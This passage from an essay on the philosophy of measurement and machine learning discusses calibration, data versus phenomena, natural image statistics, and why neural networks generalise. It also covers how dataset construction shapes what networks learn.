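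The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a more radical solution in 1927. He defined each quantity by the operation that measures it, so a length measured with a ruler and a length measured by timing light pulses are strictly two different quantities. By this definition, every procedure measures its own quantity correctly. Mercury thermometers made of crystal and of ordinary glass would measure two different temperature quantities, and Regnault would have had no reason to call either faulty.

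### From a reading to a result

Regnault had trouble with mercury thermometers because glass expands too. The height of the mercury depends on how much more it expands than its container does, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Someone who knows this can correct for it, and two thermometers with different readings may then give the same temperature.

Tal describes all measurement as a step from an *indication* to an *outcome*. An indication is the instrument's final state, such as the position of a pointer or the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, for instance that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1. To take this step, people need a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings affect each other.

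A steel ruler that is accurate at 20 °C is about 0.12 mm too long per metre at 30 °C, so its marks are slightly too far apart. If a rod lines up with the 1,000 mm mark at 30 °C, its real length is about 1,000.12 mm. Someone who corrects for the temperature will report that length, while someone who ignores it will report 1,000.00 mm from the same indication. Neither person can read the length straight off the ruler, since even reporting 1,000.00 mm assumes that the heat makes no difference.

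Calibration connects indications to outcomes. In *Calibration* (2017), Tal describes it as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's final states and features of the objects measured. This may involve a detailed physical theory of the instrument or just a table that matches readings to known standards. On accounts like Tal's, an outcome must fit what people already know about the quantity, and different instruments must give consistent outcomes.

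Measurement therefore depends on theory, but this does not mean that measurements can only confirm that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the test looks circular. But the experimenter can calibrate the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which responds to pressure and so does not depend on the law under test.

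### What is left of an experiment

Testing a theory usually takes more than one outcome, and a collection of outcomes needs its own preparation. In *Models of Data*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1962) showed how much of an experiment researchers leave out before they compare it with a theory. In his example, a person sits at a table with two keys and presses one whenever a signal light comes on. A second light then comes on above one of the keys to show which response was "correct". The experimenter repeats this 600 times with each of, say, 40 people.

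The theory under test is about how people learn from the lights. If $p$ is the probability that someone presses the left key, then after a light above the left key it becomes

$$p' = (1-\theta)\,p + \theta$$

and after a light above the right key it becomes $(1-\theta)\,p$. The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the person's rate of learning. With $p = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, one light on the left raises the probability to 0.55, and one light on the right lowers it to 0.45.

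Nobody can observe $\theta$ or $p$. On each of 600 trials, the experimenter records only which key the person pressed and which light came on, not the height of the table, the noise in the corridor or the person's mood. Suppes calls this record a *model of the data* if it also passes statistical tests of whether the experiment went as planned. For example, the lights should follow the planned probabilities for every person, those probabilities should not drift during the session, and the lights should not depend on what came before.

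Experimenters sometimes failed these tests without noticing. To reward the left key 60 percent of the time, some made exactly six of every ten left presses earn a light. This gives the right overall rate, but chance would almost never produce such a regular sequence over many trials. A person who had earned six lights in a block could not earn another until the next block, and might have learned this. The theory could then fail because of how the experimenter arranged the lights.

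Suppes arranged the process in levels. The bottom level consists of conditions that experimenters try to control but seldom write down, such as loud noises and bad smells. The levels above it are, in order, the design of the experiment, the model of the data, a model of the experiment and the theory of learning. The tests on the data establish whether the experiment was run well, and they do not depend on whether the theory of learning is true. The theory can therefore still fail to fit the data, even though the experimenter had to decide what would count as a response before there were any data.

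### The melting point of lead

In Suppes's example, the theory is about the responses that the experimenter records. James Bogen and James Woodward argued in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) that scientific theories are usually about something else. They distinguished *data*, the records that a particular experiment produces, from *phenomena*, the stable features of the world for which data are evidence. On their view, theories explain phenomena but typically neither predict nor explain data.

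Their main example was the melting point of lead. Someone who melts samples of lead and reads a thermometer each time will get a scatter of numbers. We can write the $i$th reading as

$$x_i = \mu + b + e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the true melting point, $b$ is any constant error in the instrument or method, and $e_i$ is the combined effect of small disturbances on that occasion. Bogen and Woodward assume that there is no constant error, so $b = 0$. They also assume that the disturbances are independent, similar in size and as likely to push a reading up as down. The mean of the readings is then a good estimate of $\mu$. If single readings typically miss by half a degree, the mean of 100 readings will typically miss by a twentieth of a degree.

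Scientists can estimate the melting point of lead from a set of thermometer readings even if none of them equals 327.5 °C. If one does, that is a coincidence, and the experimenter has not thereby observed the melting point. A theory of how electrons bind lead atoms together can explain why lead melts at 327.5 °C, but not why the fourth reading was 327.1, which may depend on a draught or on the angle at which someone looked at the scale. Scientists can be confident that the readings are good evidence even if they can't explain any of them.

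This answers one of the questions from the mango example. The scatter comes from the experiment, but the melting point is a property of lead, so the data can be local and man-made while the phenomenon is neither. But averaging removes only the $e_i$. If the thermometer reads two degrees high, the mean of a million readings will also be two degrees too high. Assuming that $b$ is zero therefore requires some other basis, such as a model of the thermometer.

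*The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025) describes several criticisms of the distinction. Bruce Glymour thinks it only renames the statistician's distinction between a sample and the population it comes from. Greg Lusk points out that scientists sometimes do derive data from theory. Different mixtures of gases in the atmosphere can absorb light in almost the same way, so researchers cannot tell from a measured spectrum which mixture produced it. They therefore use theory to calculate the spectrum each candidate mixture would produce, and compare the results with the measurement. Lusk's example is convincing, but it is an exception to a claim that Bogen and Woodward made only about what typically happens.

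### Programs that predict data

Norelli and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the exception routine. One of their cases is a neural network that learned to judge nodules in lung scans. Its training scans were labeled malignant or benign based on tissue samples or on following the patient. The best networks for this task had an AUC approaching 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen malignant nodule higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would yield 0.5. The network could still tell the two kinds apart when researchers matched them for size, which doctors had treated as the main sign of cancer.

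In another case, a program trained on smoking histories and questionnaires identified chest pain as a more important symptom of lung cancer than traditional models had. The paper also discusses causal networks, which are diagrams of what causes what, with a probability attached to each link. In a simple one, clouds affect both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, each of which makes the grass wet. Programs can build such networks from data, and people can use the networks to predict new data, such as how often the grass will be wet if nobody turns on the sprinkler.

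The authors conclude that people can go from data to a model and back without first identifying a phenomenon in between. They argue that such models count as modest theories because they generalise and explain. They admit that this is harder to show for the neural network, whose workings are obscure. The network does at least show that something other than size must matter.

They seem right that prediction can run directly from data to data, but it is less clear that this refutes Bogen and Woodward. In the lung case, the labels already depended on a phenomenon, because someone had examined tissue and concluded that the nodule was cancer. A learned model can also predict data partly from the quirks of a laboratory, which fits Bogen and Woodward's account. Suppose a program trains on thousands of readings of melting lead, each with the name of the thermometer and the person who read it. It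 might predict the next reading better than any theory of electrons could, because it would learn that one thermometer runs two degrees high and that one technician rounds up. Its predictions would depend partly on lead and partly on the laboratory. A test on further readings from the same laboratory would not separate the two, and the predictions might fail once the laboratory bought a new thermometer. The distinction between data and phenomena therefore still matters even when a program can predict without it.

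### What makes a record data?

For Bogen and Woodward, data are records that serve as evidence for phenomena. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli emphasizes how data are used more than the records themselves. In *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (2015), she proposes that an object is data if someone treats it as potential evidence for claims about phenomena and can pass it on to other people. A photograph, a number or a preserved plant could qualify. On her view, whether an object is data, and what it is data about, depends only on how people use it.

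Leonelli developed this view by studying how biologists share data. Bogen and Woodward had described data as tied to the setting that produced them. She replied in 2009 that biologists routinely move data between settings by giving them standard labels and removing details of the original experiment. Norelli and colleagues also report her point that claims about phenomena can be local, because communities studying different organisms use terms such as "pathogen" and "cell wall" differently.

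Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker defend a rival view in *Data Models, Representation and Adequacy-for-Purpose* (2021). They hold that data are representations produced by a process of inquiry and should be judged by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. According to Tal, Parker had earlier argued that some computer simulations can yield measurements. For example, meteorologists can estimate past weather at a place with no instruments by finding a simulation that fits readings from nearby.

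Old ships' logs illustrate the difference. Sailors hauled up seawater in canvas buckets and wrote down its temperature, and climate scientists now use the entries to study how the oceans have warmed. On Leonelli's view, the entries became data about climate when people began to treat them as evidence about it. Bokulich and Parker can add that the entries represented the sea from the start, but slightly inaccurately, because water in a canvas bucket cools by evaporation on its way to the deck. Climate scientists have to correct for this cooling because an error of a few tenths of a degree, though too small to matter to a navigator, is as large as the changes they are looking for.

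The two views agree that a record is not good or bad evidence in itself. Leonelli's view better explains how the same entries can become evidence for something their writer never considered. But it is useful to be able to say that a record is wrong about the sea before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it, and the representational view seems better for that.

### Made, or made up?

Some people conclude from this work that measurements do not describe the world as it is apart from us. Mets (2012), in *Measurement Theory, Nomological Machine And Measurement Uncertainties (In Classical Physics)*, argues that no laboratory can isolate a quantity completely, so the numbers describe an idealisation. For example, physicists describing a real pendulum accurately must allow for the stretching of the wire, the buoyancy of the bob, the motion of the support and more than a dozen other factors. Mets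 also notes that Woodward regards phenomena as features of the world, while the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks they depend on the highly artificial arrangements in which they appear.

I think the pendulum counts against Mets's conclusion. Physicists added those corrections because real pendulums did not swing as the simple formula predicted, and nobody had arranged that mismatch. An artificial procedure can also reveal something that was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* contrasts looking at a berry on a vine with extracting its juice and adding chemicals to test for copper. The chemist produces the test result, but any copper the test detects was in the berry beforehand.

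Still, a result could come entirely from the procedure used to get it, and people need some way to tell when this happens. Realists about measurement reply that different procedures often give similar results, and that the simplest explanation is that they respond to the same facts. For example, Cavendish had estimated the freezing point of mercury with a mercury thermometer, on the unproved assumption that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage when its ends are at different temperatures. As Granados Mateo describes, their readings converged on about −40 °C. Air pressure, the volume of alcohol and the voltage between two metals have little in common, so it would be a strange coincidence if all these readings were wrong by the same amount.

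The argument depends on the errors being different. Suppose two instruments measure the same true value $\mu$. Each has an error of its own, $d_1$ or $d_2$, and they share an error $c$. The difference between their readings is

$$(\mu + c + d_1) - (\mu + c + d_2) = d_1 - d_2$$

The shared error, $c$, has disappeared. Close agreement suggests that the separate errors are small, or at least similar, but people can't learn anything about $c$ from it, however many instruments agree. To rule out a large shared error, they need a reason to think the instruments have little in common.

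The most obvious thing the instruments might share is calibration, and their agreement is informative only where calibration has not forced it. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to, so that agreement is not evidence of anything. Nothing forced them to agree at 50, and they disagreed. If Pouillet had adjusted his other instruments to match the air thermometer at −40 °C, their agreement at that temperature would have been equally uninformative.

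Modern laboratories share a calibration on purpose. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* explains that people can reproduce a temperature scale more accurately than they can determine how it relates to thermodynamic temperature. Governments therefore agreed on an International Temperature Scale, based on fixed points that scientists had measured with gas thermometers. If two laboratories that use it report the same temperature to a thousandth of a degree, they have followed the scale well, but the scale could still differ from thermodynamic temperature by more than that.

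Shared expectations can have the same effect. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. Thomas Kuhn argued that chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law and correcting measurements that did not fit. They may well have been right to do so, but if chemists keep adjusting a method until it yields whole numbers, those numbers are weak evidence for the law. Whole numbers are stronger evidence when they come from a method that nobody adjusted to produce them.

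Agreement between methods can also count as evidence when none of the methods is secure. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics had alternatives, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded, but each relied on some assumption that nobody had established. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged these alternatives to be as poorly founded as Wedgwood's method and thought their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement mattered because there is no obvious reason why a mistake about how things cool would match a mistake about how air expands.

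The same test works for more ordinary records. Two assessors who trained together on one mango chart may give every fruit the same firmness score, and most of that agreement could come from the training. If their scores also correlate with the juice's sugar content, measured by a chemist who hasn't seen the chart, the training is a much less likely explanation.

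## Does the world already have the structure that learning systems use?

A rule for choosing mangoes can work because ripe fruit is both soft and sweet. It is harder to explain why a neural network can recognise a dog in a new photograph. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these calculations, called *weights*, in small steps that reduce the error on labelled examples. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so they could memorise every example and learn nothing that applies to new ones, as the rule that stored the verdict on every mango did.

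### Learning nonsense

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. They replaced the labels in a standard set of photographs with random ones, so that one truck might be labelled a frog and the next a bird. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but they failed on new pictures. With the original labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and also did well on new ones.

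Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this is a puzzle. The classical theory of learning relies on *capacity*, a measure of how flexibly a set of rules can fit any labels. If a rule from a low-capacity set fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so the rule will probably do about as well on new cases. But a network that can fit random labels has an enormous capacity, so the theory gives no useful guarantee. Zhang's team also switched off three standard techniques for restraining networks, and the networks still did well on real labels.

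Many researchers now think the answer depends on which perfect fit the training finds. For simple linear models, they can prove that the usual training method picks the fit with the smallest weights. Rules with small weights tend to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. Some researchers call this a preference for simplicity and compare it to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the name does not explain why the preference works. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to success on new cases, although classical theorems do connect such success to the capacity of a whole set of rules.

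No such theorem could hold for every problem. Suppose each mango has just three yes-or-no features, making eight kinds, and the buyer has tasted six of them. There are four possibilities for the other two kinds: both are good, both are bad, only the first is good, or only the second is good. Any rule will predict both correctly in one of these cases, one correctly in two cases, and neither correctly in the last. On average it gets half of them right, no better than tossing a coin. The *no-free-lunch theorems* generalize this result. In one version, for any learning algorithm there is some problem on which it will very probably do badly.

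A learner that succeeds must therefore have a bias that suits its problem. In Zhang's experiment, the networks, training method and photographs stayed the same and only the labels changed, yet generalisation disappeared. So the relationship between the original labels and the photographs must help to explain why the networks generalised with those labels. That relationship could come from the world, from the people who made the dataset, or from both.

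### Seventy photographs of a wood

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025, revised 2026), Batterman and Woodward argue that the structure learning systems use comes mainly from the world. Woodward, with James Bogen, had earlier distinguished data from phenomena. The classical theory allows the data to follow any probability distribution, including very awkward ones. Batterman and Woodward reply that real images follow very particular distributions, and that networks succeed because they are good at finding the kind of structure images have.

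Their first evidence comes from the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, analysed 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey in springtime, mostly of trees, rocks, hillsides and a stream. For each pixel $x$ they calculated the contrast

$$\phi(x) = \ln\frac{I(x)}{I_0}$$

where $I(x)$ is the pixel's brightness and $I_0$ is a reference brightness that makes the average contrast of the photograph zero.

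Any picture is mathematically a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to very fine stripes. The spatial frequency $k$ of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the view. The *power spectrum* $S(k)$ describes how much of the variation in contrast comes from patterns of each frequency. For the woodland photographs it was

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}$$

where $A$ reflects the overall contrast and $\eta$ was 0.19, give or take 0.01. Doubling the frequency divides the power by $2^{1.81}$, or about 3.5, whether one goes from 1 to 2 cycles per degree or from 5 to 10. This held over a range of frequencies of about 300 to 1. A relation of this form is called a *power law*, and it means that no scale is special. In pictures made of random, unrelated pixels, by contrast, all frequencies would have the same power.

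Ruderman and Bialek also averaged the contrast over blocks of pixels, up to 32 by 32. The averages had nearly the same distribution as single pixels, so zooming out on a wood leaves these statistics nearly unchanged. Both distributions have many more extreme values than a bell curve. Averages of about a thousand unrelated pixels would have followed a bell curve, so the pixels must be related over long distances.

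Ruderman later turned every pixel white if its log brightness was above zero and black otherwise, which removed all the shades of grey. The exponent $\eta$ only moved from 0.19 to 0.20. This resembles Regnault's test of thermometers, because Ruderman altered the record in a way that should not matter if the pattern belongs to the scene. He did not expect the law to survive every change. Reassigning the brightness values at random, so that similar shades were no longer similar, would probably destroy the pattern.

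Ruderman and Bialek still made choices when taking the photographs. They stopped at random points along a path, but then turned the camera until no nearby objects were in view, tilted it by less than ten degrees to avoid sky and ground, and kept only the centre of each frame. More sky would presumably have made the pictures smoother. According to *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001), the exponent with which the power falls also varies between single pictures, from 1.5 to 3, with an average near 2. So the value 0.19 may depend partly on where the camera pointed. But other researchers had found similar scaling in pictures from quite different environments, and nobody had deliberately put it there.

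### Cardboard on the ground

To explain why a photograph of a wood would follow a power law, Ruderman imagined a procedure that Batterman and Woodward describe at length. Someone walks across an endless plane, dropping cardboard cut-outs at random places. Each cut-out is a single, random shade of grey, and later ones partly cover earlier ones. A photograph of the result shows objects partly hiding other objects, as a photograph of a wood does.

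Two points on the same cut-out have the same shade, and points on different cut-outs have unrelated shades. The correlation between two points a distance $x$ apart is therefore

$$C(x) = C_0\,P_{\text{same}}(x)$$

where $C_0$ is the correlation within one object and $P_{\text{same}}(x)$ is the probability that both points show the same object. To find this probability, consider the topmost cut-out that covers at least one of the points. If it covers both, they show the same object. If it covers only one, the other point must show something lower down. Let $p_2$ be the probability that a cut-out covers both points when it lands, and $p_1$ the probability that it covers exactly one. Then

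$$P_{\text{same}}(x) = \frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x) + p_2(x)}$$

If $p_2$ is 0.03 and $p_1$ is 0.01, for instance, the two points show the same object three times in four. Ruderman showed that $P_{\text{same}}$ follows a power law if the apparent sizes of the objects do. Apparent size depends on an object's actual size and its distance from the camera, which are facts about the wood and where the photographer stands in it.

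A rival explanation is that the scaling comes from the sharp edges of objects. In an earlier version of their paper, Batterman and Woodward said Ruderman had refuted this older view, but the 2001 paper on occlusions had already defended it. A patch of constant brightness has a flat spectrum at frequencies too low to resolve it, and a spectrum that falls with exponent 3 at very high frequencies. A picture made of many patches mixes these, so an average exponent near 2 is no surprise, and the sizes of the objects need not follow any special law. If this is right, almost any world of solid, overlapping things would produce roughly the same statistics, so we could learn rather little about the world from the power law, even though the law would still come from the world.

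Ruderman also made a concession that matters here. To apply his model to real photographs, he had to mark where one object ended and the next began. He separated the stream, the rocks, the riverbank and a log, but counted leaves as parts of trees. He admitted that there is "no entirely objective way of doing this". Anyone who thinks people divide the world into objects will welcome the admission, but it affects less than it might seem to. Let $D(x)$ be the average squared difference in contrast between pixels a distance $x$ apart. Then

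$$D(x) = D_{\text{diff}}(x) - P_{\text{same}}(x)\,\big(D_{\text{diff}}(x) - D_{\text{same}}(x)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{diff}}$ are the averages for pairs on the same object and on different ones. Someone who counted every leaf separately would get different values for everything on the right. The left side would stay the same, because it depends only on the pixels. The outlines are part of the explanation of the power law, and Ruderman and Bialek had measured the law without them.

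### Sevens and fours

A wood in New Jersey is not a training set. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, looked for similar structure in five datasets that machine-learning researchers actually use. These contain handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FMNIST), celebrity faces, and two collections of small photographs of animals, vehicles and other things. For every pair of pixels, Levi and Oz calculated how the two vary together across the dataset. From the resulting table one can work out which pattern of light and dark accounts for most of the variation, which accounts for the next most, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the amount due to the $i$th pattern, then from about the tenth pattern onwards

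$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

In all five datasets, $\alpha$ was positive and at most 1/2. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the 100th pattern contributes about 2.4 times as much as the 200th. In random data with unrelated pixels, every pattern contributes about equally, so $\alpha$ is about −1. When Levi and Oz added more and more noise to the clothing pictures, $\alpha$ fell from about 1/4 to −1.

Levi and Oz had centred and normalised the data first, but centring could not have created this pattern. It subtracts the average picture, which does not change how pixels vary around their averages. Multiplying every pixel by the same number would not change $\alpha$ either.

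Batterman and Woodward go too far, though, in saying that this result corresponds precisely to Ruderman's. The number of wave patterns with frequencies up to $k$ grows roughly as $k^2$, so if we rank the woodland patterns by strength, $\lambda_i$ falls as $i^{-(2-\eta)/2}$. This makes $\alpha$ about −0.1, while Levi and Oz found only positive values. The datasets and the woodland images both follow power laws, but with different exponents. The causes may differ too. Each MNIST picture contains one digit of roughly standard size, so the law there cannot come from objects at many distances.

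A more serious problem is that Levi and Oz could reproduce the same law with artificial random data in which pixels are correlated in pairs and have no other structure. Such data contain no digits or faces. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would also leave $\alpha$ unchanged, though nobody could then recognise anything in the pictures. A power law of this kind shows that images are far from random, but it does not show what makes the objects in them recognisable.

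Batterman and Woodward turn to relations among three or more pixels, an idea they borrow from the physics of materials. Suppose a block consists of equal layers of a conductor that spreads heat at a rate of 10 and an insulator that spreads it at a rate of 1. The block spreads heat at a rate of 5.5 along the layers but only about 1.8 across them. The rate therefore depends on how the materials are arranged as well as how much of each there is. To describe complicated arrangements, physicists use *N-point correlations*, which measure how often $N$ points in a given formation all lie in the same material.

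Pairs of pixels may not be enough to tell two classes of pictures apart. For example, suppose each picture has three pixels, each black or white. Class A contains the four pictures with an even number of white pixels, and class B the four with an odd number. In both classes, each pixel is white in half the pictures, and any two are both white in a quarter of them. Averages and pairs therefore cannot separate the classes. But no picture in class A has all three pixels white, while a quarter of those in class B do.

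Batterman and Woodward, working with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, tried this on MNIST. They made the digits black and white and calculated how often two pixels a fixed distance and direction apart are both white. The plots for different digits looked much alike. Then they added a third pixel, 4 steps away in one direction and 8 in the other, and the plots for sevens and fours began to look different. They conclude that such correlations are enough to distinguish the classes. That goes further than their evidence, because they compared average plots for each digit by eye and did not classify any individual sevens or fours. The comparison does suggest that the images already contain the relevant structure.

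### What training picks up first

Maria Refinetti and colleagues (2023) studied whether networks find this structure. In their simplest case, two classes of points fill two rectangles on a plane, and a single artificial neuron learns to separate them with a straight line. Early in training, the line separates the average points of the two classes. It then tilts to account for how widely each class spreads in each direction. Later it tilts again because of fourth-order relations and comes close to the best possible line. Third-order relations contribute nothing because the rectangles are symmetrical. Refinetti's team also trained larger networks on imitations of a photograph dataset that matched its averages and pairwise correlations but only some of its further structure. The results suggested the same order of learning, although Batterman and Woodward call them somewhat preliminary.

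Later work supports this. Nora Belrose and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained networks on synthetic data that shared only low-order statistics with the real data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that the networks did well on these data early in training and then lost the ability. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same order of learning in programs that generate images by removing noise. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separated the strength of each wave pattern in an image from its *phase*, which fixes where the light and dark bands fall. Networks learned to use the strengths before the phases. Ruderman and Bialek's power spectrum contains the strengths but not the phases, so their law describes the part of an image that networks learn first.

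None of this shows why networks learn simple statistics first. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that "*nature* (or our data collection methods)" may favour patterns with simple statistics. This leaves open whether the simple statistics come from the world or from how we collect data.

Batterman and Woodward also cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who studied the weights themselves. The weights look statistically like random numbers before training and have the heavy-tailed statistics of a strongly correlated system afterward. Batterman and Woodward think the weights have taken on the correlations in the data. That may be right, but the training method could also produce heavy tails by itself. Training the same networks on data without such correlations would help test this.

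To complete their argument, Batterman and Woodward conjecture that a preference for smooth rules suits images because images are themselves fairly smooth. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. The conjecture has a gap, because the two kinds of smoothness are different. An image is smooth if its brightness changes slowly from place to place, while a rule is smooth if slightly changing an image barely changes the rule's output. Images could be smooth even if the correct rule were not.

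A referee raised a different objection, that a preference for smooth rules is a limit on the learner and so has nothing to do with the data. Batterman and Woodward answered that the network has the same preference whether the labels are real or random, but generalises only when they are real. This is a good answer, but it creates a difficulty for them, because it shows that the structure of the images is not enough for generalisation. The mislabelled photographs had exactly the same power law and correlations among pixels as the correctly labelled ones.

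### What the makers of a dataset contribute

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several explanations of why the learner's bias suits its problems, and endorse none of them. One is that the world is simple. They find this too sweeping and point out that if the success of machine learning is our evidence that the world is simple, this simplicity does little to explain the success. Batterman and Woodward's approach is more local, since it concerns only images. A third explanation, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call constructivist, is that the data are simple partly because of what people do. People decide how to classify things, collect records of them and combine the records into datasets, which may make simple patterns easy to find in the data.

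Sterkenburg and colleagues suppose only that preparing the data "somehow" yields datasets with simple patterns, which a machine can find by trying a great many possible patterns. They do not claim that people plant these patterns, since an image-recognition program receives only colour values and nobody tells it to look for ears. They add that the world may still be part of what causes the patterns.

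The word "somehow" is the weak point. For the power law, we can check how much each likely step could have contributed. Removing the greys barely changed the exponent, and centring could not have changed it. Pointing the camera away from the sky may have shifted it. It is hard to see what else people did that would make pixels hundreds of places apart vary together.

The constructivist has a better case with labels. The 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, one of Levi and Oz's datasets, could have been sorted in an astronomical number of ways. Its makers chose ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships, that people can tell apart by looking. They could instead have sorted the pictures by whether the photographer was left-handed. Those labels would have been true, but probably about as hard for a network to learn as random ones. So a pattern can be real and still be useless to a learner that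 has only the pixels. But the frog class works only because frogs look alike, and labellers could not make left-handed photographers' pictures look alike by agreeing on the labels.

Batterman and Woodward also mention that learners are helped by how few pictures fall between a cat and a dog. This is mostly a fact about animals, but it also depends on the choice of classes. If the classes had been "young dog" and "old dog", many pictures would have fallen in between.

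The form of the record matters as well. Neural networks of the usual kinds tend to do worse on tables than methods based on decision trees. Batterman and Woodward take this as support for their view, because tables lack the local correlations and smooth regions of images. They are right that it shows the data matter, but the person recording an object decides whether the record keeps the structure that networks use so well. One can photograph a mango or enter its colour and softness in a row of a table. Neighbouring points on the skin become neighbouring pixels in the photograph, whereas the order of the columns in the table makes no difference.

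Preparation can even add structure by accident. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* describes methods that alter images so that their simplest statistics no longer reveal the class. One method gives every class the same averages and pairwise correlations. In some cases, this alteration introduced patterns in the higher-order statistics that revealed the class but had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. After long training, the networks learned to use these patterns.

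Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that their constructivist option fits some cases badly. With natural language on the internet, they say, "we can hardly speak of data construction at all", because people only tag the material as language and the machines take it in. This seems right about grammar, which the people who collected the web pages did not put there. But people wrote the text for other people, so its structure, unlike a forest's, is man-made even where the makers of the dataset found it.

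Collectors can also destroy structure that they did not make. Language models are capable of *in-context learning*, which means picking up a new pattern from examples in the input without any change to the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 experiment on when this ability appears. The training data needed a long tail of rare items and had to be *bursty*, meaning that an item that had just occurred was likely to occur again soon. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead. Ordinary writing is bursty because an article about mangoes keeps mentioning mangoes. Shuffling all the sentences on the web would keep every word but remove most of this burstiness, so much of what collectors of text contribute is preserving its order.

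### When different models agree

If structure in the world explains what networks learn, networks trained on different data should learn similar things. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces in one of its layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that better models come closer to representing that reality whatever they trained on. Huh's team reported that more capable models had more similar representations, even when one model handled images and the other text.

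The main method was to compare neighbours. Suppose two models each process the same 1,000 items. For each item, one lists the ten others with the closest representations in each model, then counts how many items are on both lists. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred. If two models share three in ten, their representations partly match in which items are close together.

Other measures compare all the distances at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these measures can rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. To correct for this, they shuffled the items in one model, so that any remaining similarity was accidental, and counted only similarity beyond that level. Most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. The models still had similar near neighbours, even between images and text, but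 the distances to those neighbours differed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed a real trend, so the question of global convergence is still open. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can make global convergence vanish.

This is hard to answer partly because nobody has settled when two models have the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that nearly any two models will match on a limited sample if we can freely stretch and mix the numbers in their representations before comparing them, but hardly any will match if all distances must be the same in both.

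Even if models did agree reliably, the structure of the world would be only one possible explanation. As with thermometers, agreement between two models can't be used to test anything they have in common. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. On one global measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design and from the inputs they both processed. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training reflects shared design and the shared statistics of language. Gröger and colleagues found this type of measure unreliable, so the exact scores may not mean much, but the comparison shows that models can score high without any learning.

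*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models might converge on a shared statistical account of whatever generates their observations, but that it would not follow that there is a single underlying reality they all represent. Still, the surviving evidence that image models and text models agree about near neighbours is hard to attribute to shared design alone, so something outside the models is probably partly responsible.

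But the world outside the models includes people, who chose what to photograph and what to write about. An image model and a text model may both place huskies near wolves. The image model presumably does so because the animals look alike. The text model may do so because people who write about huskies often mention wolves, though they do this partly because of the resemblance.

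## What do people decide when they prepare a dataset?

People start shaping a dataset when they decide what they want to find out, before anyone takes a photograph or fills in a form. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen recalls meeting researchers who were building a program to make "good art". They measured good art by how many hours people spent watching Netflix. Nguyen objected that this might favour whatever was most addictive. The researchers answered that they would use a better large dataset if he could show them one, but he thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist.

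When people choose a question, they also choose which cases count as successes. Nguyen describes programs that predict "student success", which administrators had defined by graduation and drop-out rates. Students might have preferred a definition based on mental health or friendships. Someone who graduated on time but was miserable throughout would then count as a failure, and training on the same student records would produce a different program.

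### From a question to a table

After choosing the question, people choose the population, the cases that the dataset is supposed to represent. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition programs, consists of pictures that people posted on Flickr and other websites in the 2000s. Högberg and colleagues call it a convenience sample, which does not represent all photographers. People presumably post fewer of their blurred and badly framed pictures, so a collection of security-camera images with the same classes would have been a harder test. When other researchers rebuilt part of ImageNet, they found that even sampling differently from the same source can change the measured accuracy by a large amount.

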